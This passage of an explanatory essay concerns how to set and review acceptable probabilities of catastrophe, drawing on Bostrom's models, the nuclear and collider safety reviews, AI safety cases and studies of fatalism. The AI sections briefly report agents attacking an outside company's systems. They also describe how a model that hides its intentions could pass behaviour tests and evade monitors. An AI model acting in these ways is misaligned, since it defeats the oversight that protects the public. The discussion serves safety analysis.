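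Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, since this simple model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. With that option, the best delay depends on both the risk and the speed of safety work. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for safety work that cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year:

- If the risk starts at 5%, launch at once.
- If it starts at 20%, wait about eight months.
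- If it starts at 50%, wait a little over nine years.

If safety work makes no progress, launching at once is best even at a 95% risk of catastrophe, because everyone now alive would otherwise die. But if people value later years less than earlier ones, at a discount of 3% a year, the best choice with no safety progress and a starting risk of 50% is never to launch. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once people can study a finished system, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release.

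Many people would refuse a gamble even if it raised their life expectancy. Bostrom accepts that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, and his later models allow for this reluctance. The allowance is mild, since doubling the length of a life still makes it about 67% more valuable. Applying it to the simple model lowers the 97% threshold only to about 93%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach. He guesses, without citing a survey, that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. If he is right, a laboratory could estimate the risk correctly, find it below every threshold in Bostrom's paper and still have no right to proceed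 without that consent.

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which Bostrom says he will consider in later work. Bostrom's own essay *Astronomical Waste* is the best-known source of the opposing argument. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* explains that argument before rejecting it: faster progress might save billions of lives, but extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who could have lived later.

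Counting future people in the formula can greatly lower the threshold. Suppose that, for each person now alive, future generations would live a million years in total, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. The value of the future is then 1,000,040 years without superintelligence and 1,001,400 years with it, and the threshold drops from 97% to about 0.14%.

That figure assumes humanity would otherwise survive. If there were a 10% chance that something else would wipe humanity out early, and superintelligence would remove that danger, the threshold would rise again to about 10%. Someone who gives great weight to future generations should therefore mainly ask whether AI would cause more extinction risk than it prevents. They should also be willing to wait a long time for safer AI, because 50 years is very little compared with a million years of life.

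Governments can justify spending more on safety without settling this dispute. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that following the argument from future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people now alive, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it.

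### What regulators accept from other hazards

Regulators of dangerous industries work with far smaller probabilities than these. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most that an industrial activity may impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core is 1 in 10,000 a year, though such an accident may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island in 1979. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit of about three in a million for the risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere.

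The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recently suggested a much more permissive limit for AI. It would cap the existential risk that each leading AI company may create, for example at 1% a month. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how to convert such a cap into a total probability. A steady risk of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. That is more than 1,000 times the British limit. If five companies each ran the full risk independently, the total probability would be about 45% a year.

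The comparison is not quite fair, because the benefits differ. If a reactor is too dangerous, a country can get electricity from another source, but supporters of advanced AI say that nothing else could double human lifespans. The British limit also applies to long-running activities, while the proposed cap is meant for a short period of rapid AI development. Even so, a government that adopted the cap would allow a danger that it would forbid a chemical plant to impose on its neighbours, and it would need to explain which benefits justify the difference.

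Such a cap may also be hard to meet. Gan models a laboratory that must stay under a cap close to 1% a month while reaching each stage of development no more than a year late. At full speed, the risk of catastrophe is 75%, based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. If the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research, the total risk can fall to 8%, but this reduces the value of its services to customers over five years by 13%. The risk falls this far only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody has measured how much a month of it lowers the risk. A risk of 8% is still above Jones's 4.9% threshold.

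### Why a company may accept more risk than society should

A company's threshold can be much higher than society's, even when both use the same estimate. Suppose a project would earn a company $100 billion if it succeeded. If it ended in catastrophe, the company would lose everything it owns, worth $400 billion. Going ahead pays for the company when the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

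(1 − p) × 100 > p × 400, which means p < 20%.

Suppose society would gain $300 billion, including the company's share, and a catastrophe would cost it $30 trillion. Society's threshold is then 300/(300 + 30,000), or about 1%. If the true risk is 10%, the company gains on average by going ahead while society loses heavily. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so other people bear nearly all the damage.

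The company's threshold can also be lower than society's. If customers received most of the benefit and the company earned only $2 billion, its threshold would be about 0.5%.

The head of a laboratory would die in an extinction too, but may still accept more risk than is justified for humanity. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept more than that, because they ignore the future generations who would never live. Binder concludes that sharing safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. If a technique cuts the risk of launching from 30% to 15%, a selfish developer who would have waited may now go ahead.

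### Whether a better estimate would change the decision

Before paying for a better estimate, a government can ask whether any plausible result would move someone's estimate across their threshold. For example, a minister might accept Jones's 4.9% threshold and think the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 11%. The minister's estimate is then the average, 6%, so the minister rejects the AI. A study that revealed the true risk would have an even chance of showing that it is 1%, which would change the decision.

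On the scale used for Jones's model, rejecting the AI is worth 325, while going ahead at a 1% risk is worth about 338. The study has an even chance of leading to that gain of about 13, so it is worth about 6.5, or six and a half years of consumption for each person. All of that value comes from the chance that the study makes the minister less cautious. If it could only return 6% or 16%, the minister would reject the AI either way, and the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

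Better information can also justify a longer delay. Bostrom models a decision-maker who doesn't initially know which of seven values, from 1% to 99%, is the true risk, and who receives safety test results over time. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to just over 5 years and lower the average risk at launch. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. The decision-maker does better in both because they launch dangerous systems later and safer ones sooner. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results affect their decisions.

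The medians published by forecasters and researchers, from 0.38% to 12.3%, lie on both sides of Jones's thresholds of 1.9% and 4.9%, so someone who accepts either threshold has good reason to want a better estimate. Someone who accepts Bostrom's 97% would go ahead at any of those medians, and someone whose threshold is 0.14% would refuse at all of them. To change either person's mind, an adviser would do better to discuss what that person values, or how much a delay would lower the risk.

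Spending decisions are more sensitive to small changes in the estimate, because a government can raise or lower a safety budget by small amounts. A revision from 3% to 5% might not change a decision about a ban or a launch but might still justify a larger budget, if the extra money would remove more of the risk.

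## Reviewing an estimate that decides whether to go ahead

Sometimes people use an estimate of the chance of catastrophe to decide whether a particular test, experiment or release may proceed. An assessment used this way affects the decision more directly than a survey of researchers does, because a high enough figure ought to stop the work. But the people who write these assessments often belong to the project or want its results. Physicists wrote them for the first atomic bomb and for two particle colliders, and AI companies have begun to write them for training runs.

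### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released could heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Physicists on the bomb project studied the question before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against ignition in a 1946 report. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes the report as a summary of the relevant calculations.

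The three physicists compared the energy that hot air gains with the energy it loses. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments pass much of their energy to electrons, and fast electrons give off radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the radiation escapes without heating the next layer. The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the electrons radiate it away, and the physicists found that the losses were larger at every temperature.

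Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for instance, that two nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains by a factor of roughly two at the most dangerous temperature. A bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear fuel to heat enough air to that temperature, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

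Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the physicists left open a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way. They also wanted further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, still finds the argument convincing.

Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million has a much weaker basis. In an interview published in 1959, Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, apparently told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the risk had been above that limit, and that the calculated risk was slightly below it. Kent could not see how anyone had calculated such a figure, since the physicists' report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central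 to the theoretical work. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the number, because Compton never seems to have corrected her.

If Compton did mean three in a million as a limit, he was willing to accept a large risk, equal to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of about 2.3 billion people. But Inside Science also quotes him as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, which suggests he would have tolerated no risk at all. Germany had also surrendered two months before the test, so the danger that might have justified the risk in 1942 no longer existed.

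### Strange matter and black holes

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea but mentioned that the collider might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary atoms.

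Kent lists five things that would have to be true for a strangelet to destroy the Earth: strange matter is stable, negatively charged strangelets can last long enough to matter, RHIC can make one, it survives the collisions that slow it down, and it then absorbs nuclei in a runaway reaction. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) adds that positively charged strangelets, or ones that decay quickly enough, would not start this reaction.

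Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they concluded that well-established physics firmly ruled out the disasters and saw no reason to delay RHIC. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also concluded that RHIC was safe.

Both groups backed up the theory with evidence from nature. Fast particles called cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions similar to RHIC's, without destroying it. The CERN group reasoned that astronomers would see more stars explode if strangelets were destroying them. The physicists used this evidence to calculate upper bounds on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. The CERN group's main bound was 2 in 100 million. The Brookhaven reviewers calculated bounds from about 2 in 10 billion to 1 in 10,000, depending on their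 assumptions, and said that even the weaker ones left "a comfortable margin of error".

An upper bound is the most a risk could be, not an estimate of it, and the true risk could be zero. Kent objects that a bound reassures people only if they would go ahead knowing that the true risk was equal to it. He multiplied each bound by the world's population, then six billion, to get expected deaths. The CERN group's bound allows up to 120, and Kent argues that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill that many people. The Brookhaven reviewers later refined their weakest bound to 1 in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths.

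Kent also suggests that the reviewers may have misled themselves by treating strong evidence against near-certain disaster as strong evidence of safety. Under their weakest assumptions, the Moon has had about 10,000 times as many chances to produce a dangerous strangelet as RHIC would have. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon's chance of surviving this long would have been about e^(−10,000), which is practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster, but it is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk. At that level of risk, the Moon would have been expected to meet just one dangerous strangelet, and its chance of surviving would have been e^(−1), or 37%.

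Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply a bound by the world's population. But governments often compare risks by their expected deaths, so Kent's calculation is reasonable as long as nobody takes 120 deaths as a prediction. A better defence is that RHIC's scientific benefits might justify some risk. Kent accepts that they might, but points out that this would be a reason to take the risk, whereas the physicists had told the public that the risk was negligible.

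After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven reviewers removed the reassuring descriptions of their bounds and relied on the theoretical arguments, which Kent did not dispute. The experiment may well have been safe, even though the published case for its safety was partly wrong. The collider, RHIC, started in 2000 without disaster, but one safe outcome cannot show which bound was right.

The question of black holes came up again with CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a safety analysis. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) praises it for not depending on a single argument. Giddings and Mangano first argued that several physical theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate almost immediately, then considered black holes that last, in case those theories are wrong.

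If a collider could make lasting black holes, cosmic rays would already have made them on Earth. The Earth would have stopped any that had an electric charge, and its survival would show that those are harmless. Only neutral black holes could have passed through the Earth while slower ones from a collider stayed behind. But black holes that do not evaporate probably could not lose their charge either.

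The third argument applies if even this is wrong. Giddings and Mangano calculated how quickly a trapped black hole would grow. In some versions of the theory, it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. In the versions where it would take less time, black holes made by cosmic rays would also get stuck in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser than the Earth, and would destroy them quickly. Astronomers observe such stars that are much too old for that to be happening.

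Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but did not publish a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later mentioned a probability below 10^(−40) at a conference in Oxford. Such a small number is also a problem, because the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far higher.

### Adding the chance that the safety argument is wrong

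When a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. Ord and colleagues show how to add the chance of a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X if A is true) × P(A) + P(X if A is false) × P(A is false).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a one in a million risk of catastrophe. The reader's estimate should therefore be about a thousand times the report's figure, with nearly all of it coming from the possibility of a mistake.

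The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the same scrutiny as leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments have more places to go wrong. The CERN group's case for RHIC had around 30 steps, so even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

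That case did contain a flaw. In 2005, five years after RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, the few remaining observers would still see an intact world, so the survival of the Earth is weaker evidence than it seems. They repaired the argument with a model of when planets form and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. This helped RHIC's case, but it depends on the model being right. Kent also corrected a figure in his own paper in 2015, which had overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two.

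Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test on 1 March 1954, shows that experts can make a deadly mistake even when they know that lives depend on the answer. The designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers' arithmetic was correct, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, a material in the bomb that supplied most of the energy. Checking the same calculation again would not have revealed the missing reaction.

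The physicists who studied atmospheric ignition exaggerated every quantity they were unsure of. This protected them against underestimating a known reaction, but not against missing one that nobody had thought of. They acknowledged this in their report as a "distant probability" but did not try to put a number on it.

The weakest part of the formula is the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider. They imagine a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed. The collider would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 0.15%, and they think it would be bold to assume this without an argument. Someone who put that chance at one in a million would get less than one expected death and could go ahead. The formula doesn't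 settle which estimate is right, but it does make clear that the disagreement is about this probability.

A second, independent argument can greatly lower the estimated risk, because both arguments would have to fail. The three arguments about black holes are therefore stronger together than one very careful argument. The formula matters much less when the original estimate is high. If an adviser puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, a small allowance for error barely changes the estimate, but when a company claims that a training run is almost certainly safe, the chance of a mistake in its reasoning may make up most of the risk.

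### Safety cases for AI training

In 2025 Tegmark, citing the Trinity test as a precedent, urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant" before building a superintelligent system. This is the probability that people would lose control of the system. Calculating it would at least force a company to set out its reasoning. But Compton's own figure probably did not come from a calculation. The Trinity physicists could rely on tested laws about how hot matter radiates, while no such law predicts how an AI system far more capable than its makers will behave.

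A Compton constant would therefore depend on judgement, as the survey estimates do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal, because risk managers often have to decide with only imprecise and contested probabilities. A company deciding whether to start a training run judges the risk even if it doesn't write down a number.

So far, companies have relied mainly on thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. The company undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. In system cards, the reports published with new models, companies tend to say whether a model has reached a threshold and why they consider the safeguards adequate, but they rarely give a probability of catastrophe. A minister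 who reads such a card learns that the company is satisfied, but cannot compare the remaining risk with the 1 in 10,000 a year that Britain's safety regulator tolerates from industry.

A safety case is more demanding. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already write safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour) on a leading model. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors.

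The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines covered only this stage of training. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider process that requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

Ord and colleagues' formula applies directly to such a case. Suppose a company argues that a training run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. The reviewer's estimate is then about 1 in 2,000, or 50 times the company's. These numbers are invented, but serious flaws in containment have occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI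 concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which means running a model in a restricted computing environment to keep it away from outside systems.

OpenAI now combines several layers of protection, including sandboxes, monitoring and training the model to behave as intended. This resembles the layered argument about black holes, but these layers are less clearly independent. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but 1 time in 100 if the same trick by a capable model defeats both. For example, a model that hid its intentions could both pass tests of its behaviour and escape monitoring of its reasoning.

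Outside reviewers have begun to test some of these assumptions. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, is assessing four claims about OpenAI's models: that training gave them no incentive to subvert their developers, that tests designed to provoke subversion do not produce it, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts is good evidence only if monitors would have noticed one. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same kind of weakness in the argument for RHIC.

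### Setting the limit and choosing who can stop the work

Whoever commissions an assessment to decide whether to go ahead should set the acceptable risk before anyone calculates the actual risk. Kent recommends this for every experiment that might conceivably cause a global catastrophe. He suggests, by comparison with British rules on radioactive waste, that the yearly risk should be far below one in 10^15, and he accepts that such a strict limit might delay or rule out some experiments.

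Without a limit on acceptable risk, reviewers can call almost any result safe. The Brookhaven reviewers first wrote that the CERN group's bound, about 2 in a billion a year, was 100 million times lower than RHIC's safety required. This implied that they would have accepted a 20% yearly chance of destroying the Earth. They can't have meant this, and Kent attributes the statement to confusion. A limit agreed beforehand would have exposed the mistake immediately.

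OpenAI has proposed fixing limits in advance for the whole industry. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building systems beyond an agreed level. The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests placing models on a common scale partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is much easier to measure than the risk of catastrophe, and a rival or regulator could check it. But it measures capability, so someone still has to decide how much capability is safe with a given set of safeguards.

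The people who know a project best will usually have to do the calculation, and someone else should try to prove them wrong. Kent proposes in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that one group should make the case for safety while another looks for flaws and for dangers nobody has considered. Ord and colleagues suggest that the two teams criticise each other's work repeatedly. They also recommend having independent researchers reproduce the calculations, and checking any model that predicts smaller, more common accidents against how often those accidents happen.

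At Brookhaven, the reviewers were physicists judging an experiment in their own field. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the outcome, including specialists in risk, because a physicist who can calculate a bound is not necessarily qualified to say whether the public should accept the risk. But outsiders may lack the technical knowledge or the access to find a flaw.

OpenAI's first line of review is internal. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the September guidelines, several senior managers would examine each safety case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes make it harder for a majority to overrule one worried manager, but everyone who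 holds a veto works for a company that profits from new models.

In November 2026 OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice but argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, though not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These terms let outsiders find and describe problems, which is a weaker power than being able to stop the run.

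Before the results arrive, a reviewer should also ask the project's leaders which result would make them stop. Compton claimed he had an answer. The Brookhaven reviewers eventually declined to say what risk would be acceptable, so no bound they calculated could have counted as too high. OpenAI's vetoes and reviews give it a way to stop, and it has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

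Permission to go ahead should lapse if the argument behind it changes. The US government authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the Brookhaven reviewers' first report. Kent knew of no attempt to renew that authorisation after the reviewers revised the report, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. *The Black Hole Case* says that press interest faded after the reassuring reports and did not return when the errors became known. OpenAI's guidelines would make one kind of reconsideration automatic by pausing the affected training run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time.

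## Recognising when a higher estimate makes people less careful

A high enough risk estimate ought to stop a dangerous experiment or training run, but a higher estimate can also make people less careful. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain may see little point in being careful, because care would no longer make much difference. Economists call this rational fatalism, and it can happen without panic or bad reasoning.

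### When a higher risk weakens the case for care

The economist Jason Kerwin developed a model of this response for people at risk of catching HIV. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, starts with the risk of infection from a single exposure, x. If exposures are independent, the chance of escaping infection n times in a row is (1 − x)^n, so the total risk is

1 − (1 − x)^n.

People can avoid only some exposures. Others have already happened or will happen whatever the person intends, for instance because a condom breaks. An additional exposure matters only if the person would otherwise have stayed uninfected. For someone with four unavoidable exposures, a fifth therefore adds x × (1 − x)^4 to the total risk.

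| Risk per exposure | Chance of escaping the first four | Risk added by a fifth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 66% | 6.6 |
| 20% | 41% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.009 |

Raising an estimate from 1% to 10% gives someone a much stronger reason to avoid the fifth exposure, but raising it from 20% to 50% leaves them with a weaker reason than before, because they now think they are probably infected already or soon will be.

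Kerwin finds the exact turning point by letting exposure increase by tiny amounts instead of one whole act at a time. Let k stand for −ln(1 − x), which makes the total risk 1 − e^(−kn). A slight increase in exposure then adds risk at the rate k × e^(−kn). As the danger grows, k rises but e^(−kn), the chance of having escaped so far, falls. Their product is largest when k = 1/n, which means

x = 1 − exp(−1/n).

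Above this value, a higher risk per exposure weakens the case for care. The turning point is 63% with one exposure and 22% with four. (The table peaks at 20% instead because it adds a whole fifth exposure.) With either number of exposures, the total risk at the turning point is 63%, so repeated small risks can produce fatalism as easily as one large risk.

Care is still useful past the turning point. At 30% per exposure, avoiding the fifth exposure lowers the total risk by 7.2 percentage points, only slightly less than at the peak. A person should give up only if the remaining benefit is smaller than the burden of being careful. The same reasoning applies to someone trying to protect a partner who they think is probably already infected.

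### Correcting exaggerated beliefs about HIV

Kerwin tested the model in 2012 in the Zomba district of southern Malawi. The typical participant thought that having unprotected sex once with an HIV-positive partner was nearly a thousand times as risky as it is. A school textbook may have encouraged this belief with its story of a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

Interviewers in a randomly chosen half of 70 villages told people that regular unprotected sex with an infected partner carries about a 10% chance of catching HIV in a year. People without this information put the yearly risk at 91% on average, and the information lowered that estimate by almost 40 percentage points. One to four months later, the interviewers re-interviewed 1,292 of the original 1,503 participants.

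Sexual activity rose by 11% on average, as one would expect when people learn that sex is less dangerous than they thought. But it fell by 49% among the tenth of participants who had initially thought the risk was highest. The model's explanation is that these people had thought they were bound to catch HIV, and the lower figure gave them a reason to be careful.

That tenth contained only 112 people, and Kerwin could not assign their initial beliefs at random. They were older than the other participants and had been sexually active for longer. The fall remained when he adjusted for such differences. However, among people with the highest initial beliefs, those who heard the information went from 1.7 sex acts a week to 0.9, while those who did not went from 1.9 to 2.6. The increase in the second group accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two changes.

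As the model predicts, the fall was larger among people who had been more sexually active. But the turning point appeared at an initial belief above 80%, and the change was sudden, whereas the formula implies a gradual change that starts earlier. In *People think it's easy to contract HIV. That's a good thing, right?*, Kerwin had used a different method and put the turning point at about 75%. He suggests that people may think they are safe below a certain amount of exposure and sure to be infected above it.

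The trial is good evidence that a lower estimate can make some very frightened people more careful. Kerwin's model implies that a higher estimate would make such people less careful, but the trial did not raise anyone's estimate.

### Two experiments early in the Covid-19 pandemic

*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2020) directly compared higher and lower estimates in an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. One group read that a person with the virus infects two others on average, and another read that the figure was five. Both figures were within the range experts gave in late March 2020. Participants' average guess was 28 before they read the message, and afterwards it was 21 in the first group and 26 in the second.

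Of the people who read the lower figure, 93% said they would avoid meeting people at high risk over the following week. The share was 2.3 percentage points lower in the group that read the higher figure, and the difference was 2.6 points when the question was about their behaviour two months later. The higher figure also reduced the share who said they would still be washing their hands frequently in two months, by 1.3 points from 98%. It had no clear effect on handwashing over the next week or on willingness to work from home.

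These effects are small and concern what people said they would do. Akesson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say their finding needs replication. Kerwin adds that they did not find the pattern his model predicts, which is fatalism only among people whose initial beliefs were very high.

In Akesson and colleagues' own model, p is the chance that a person catches the virus even if they stay at home, and q is the further chance that they catch it from friends if they socialise. Staying at home lowers their risk by q × (1 − p). If bad news raises p and q by the same amount, it can weaken the case for staying at home only when the total risk from socialising is at least 75%. If it mainly raises p, it can weaken the case at a much lower total risk, because the person learns that the danger comes mostly from things they cannot avoid.

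An experiment with 928 Americans a week earlier produced the more familiar result, that a lower estimate makes people less careful. In *Socially Optimal Mistakes?*, Abel, Byker and Carpenter (2020) found that people tended to overestimate the chance that the virus would kill someone of their own age and often underestimated the danger to the elderly. The researchers told some participants the actual death rate for their own age group, then offered everyone two videos and secretly recorded who finished them.

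Learning about their own risk made participants 9 percentage points less likely to finish a video about protecting older people, a relative drop of 28%. The drop disappeared among participants who also learned the death rate for the elderly. The information did not change how many people finished a shorter video about protecting themselves, and learning only about their own risk did not reduce donations to a public health fund.

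The two experiments corrected different beliefs, one about how infectious a virus is and the other about how deadly it is. Learning that a virus is more infectious can make care seem futile because the virus is harder to avoid, while learning that it is deadlier should strengthen the case for care because each infection is worse but no harder to avoid. An estimate of AI catastrophe can rise for either reason. If researchers discover that a likely failure would kill far more people than they thought, a minister has more reason to prevent it, but if they discover that the known safeguards do not work, the minister may have less reason to pay for them.

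Abel and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about relying on stated intentions. Participants who learned about the danger to the elderly said they were less likely to cancel a dinner party because of the virus, but they were no less likely than the comparison group to finish a video about protecting older people. Finishing a two-minute video is a modest measure of caution, but it does measure behaviour.

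In a follow-up with 193 people, many said the correct death rate was about what they had expected, even when their guess had been ten times too high. They may have thought of both 0.2% and 2% as "low". Among those who learned only about their own age group and said the risk was higher than they had thought, 72% had actually overestimated it.

### Fear with and without a way to respond

Fear can also lead to inaction in people who have not worked out any probabilities. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an influential explanation, the Extended Parallel Process Model. *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012) explains that people who hear a warning first judge how likely and how serious the threat is. They ignore the message if the threat seems minor. Otherwise, they consider whether the recommended action works and whether they can take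 it.

People who answer yes to both questions try to control the danger, while those who answer no to either one try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the warning as manipulation. For example, a woman who fears breast cancer may go for screening if she thinks it helps and has time for it, but she may stop listening to warnings if she thinks screening is useless or cannot afford it.

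People may also reject an effective action because they think the harm to their social standing would outweigh the benefit. At a focus group in rural Namibia, a pregnant woman said she would rather her baby died than take a drug that could protect it from HIV. She feared that taking the drug and feeding her baby formula would make them both outcasts; money and access were not the problem. Her case suggests that an adviser who wants a minister to act on a warning should find out what the minister's colleagues and supporters would think of the action, as well as whether it would work.

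Witte's theory predicts that a frightening message changes behaviour only if people also believe they can respond. In 2000 she and Mike Allen reviewed 96 studies and found stronger support for a simpler account, in which a greater threat and a more convincing solution each make people more likely to change their behaviour, independently of the other. Ferrara and colleagues add that stronger fear messages also produced more defensive reactions, especially when they said little about what people could do. Raising the perceived threat can therefore move some people to act while making others defensive.

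*Appealing to Fear*, a larger review by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), covers 127 papers with 248 separate samples and challenges the common claim that frightening people usually backfires. According to Glessmer's blog post *Currently reading about how appealing to fear is effective*, the review found that fear appeals influence behaviour in the intended direction under almost all conditions and hardly ever backfire. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that critics still argue that fear appeals trigger defensive reactions and work only in rare cases.

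Much of the research on such messages measures attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour. It compared presentations about tetanus vaccination with and without frightening content, and found no difference in how many people got vaccinated.

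The review by Tannenbaum and colleagues is compatible with Kerwin's trial, because an average can hide a fatalistic minority. If a warning makes nine people in ten 10% more careful and the tenth half as careful, average caution still rises by 4%. But if the tenth person heads a leading AI laboratory, the extra care from the other nine may not make up for the loss.

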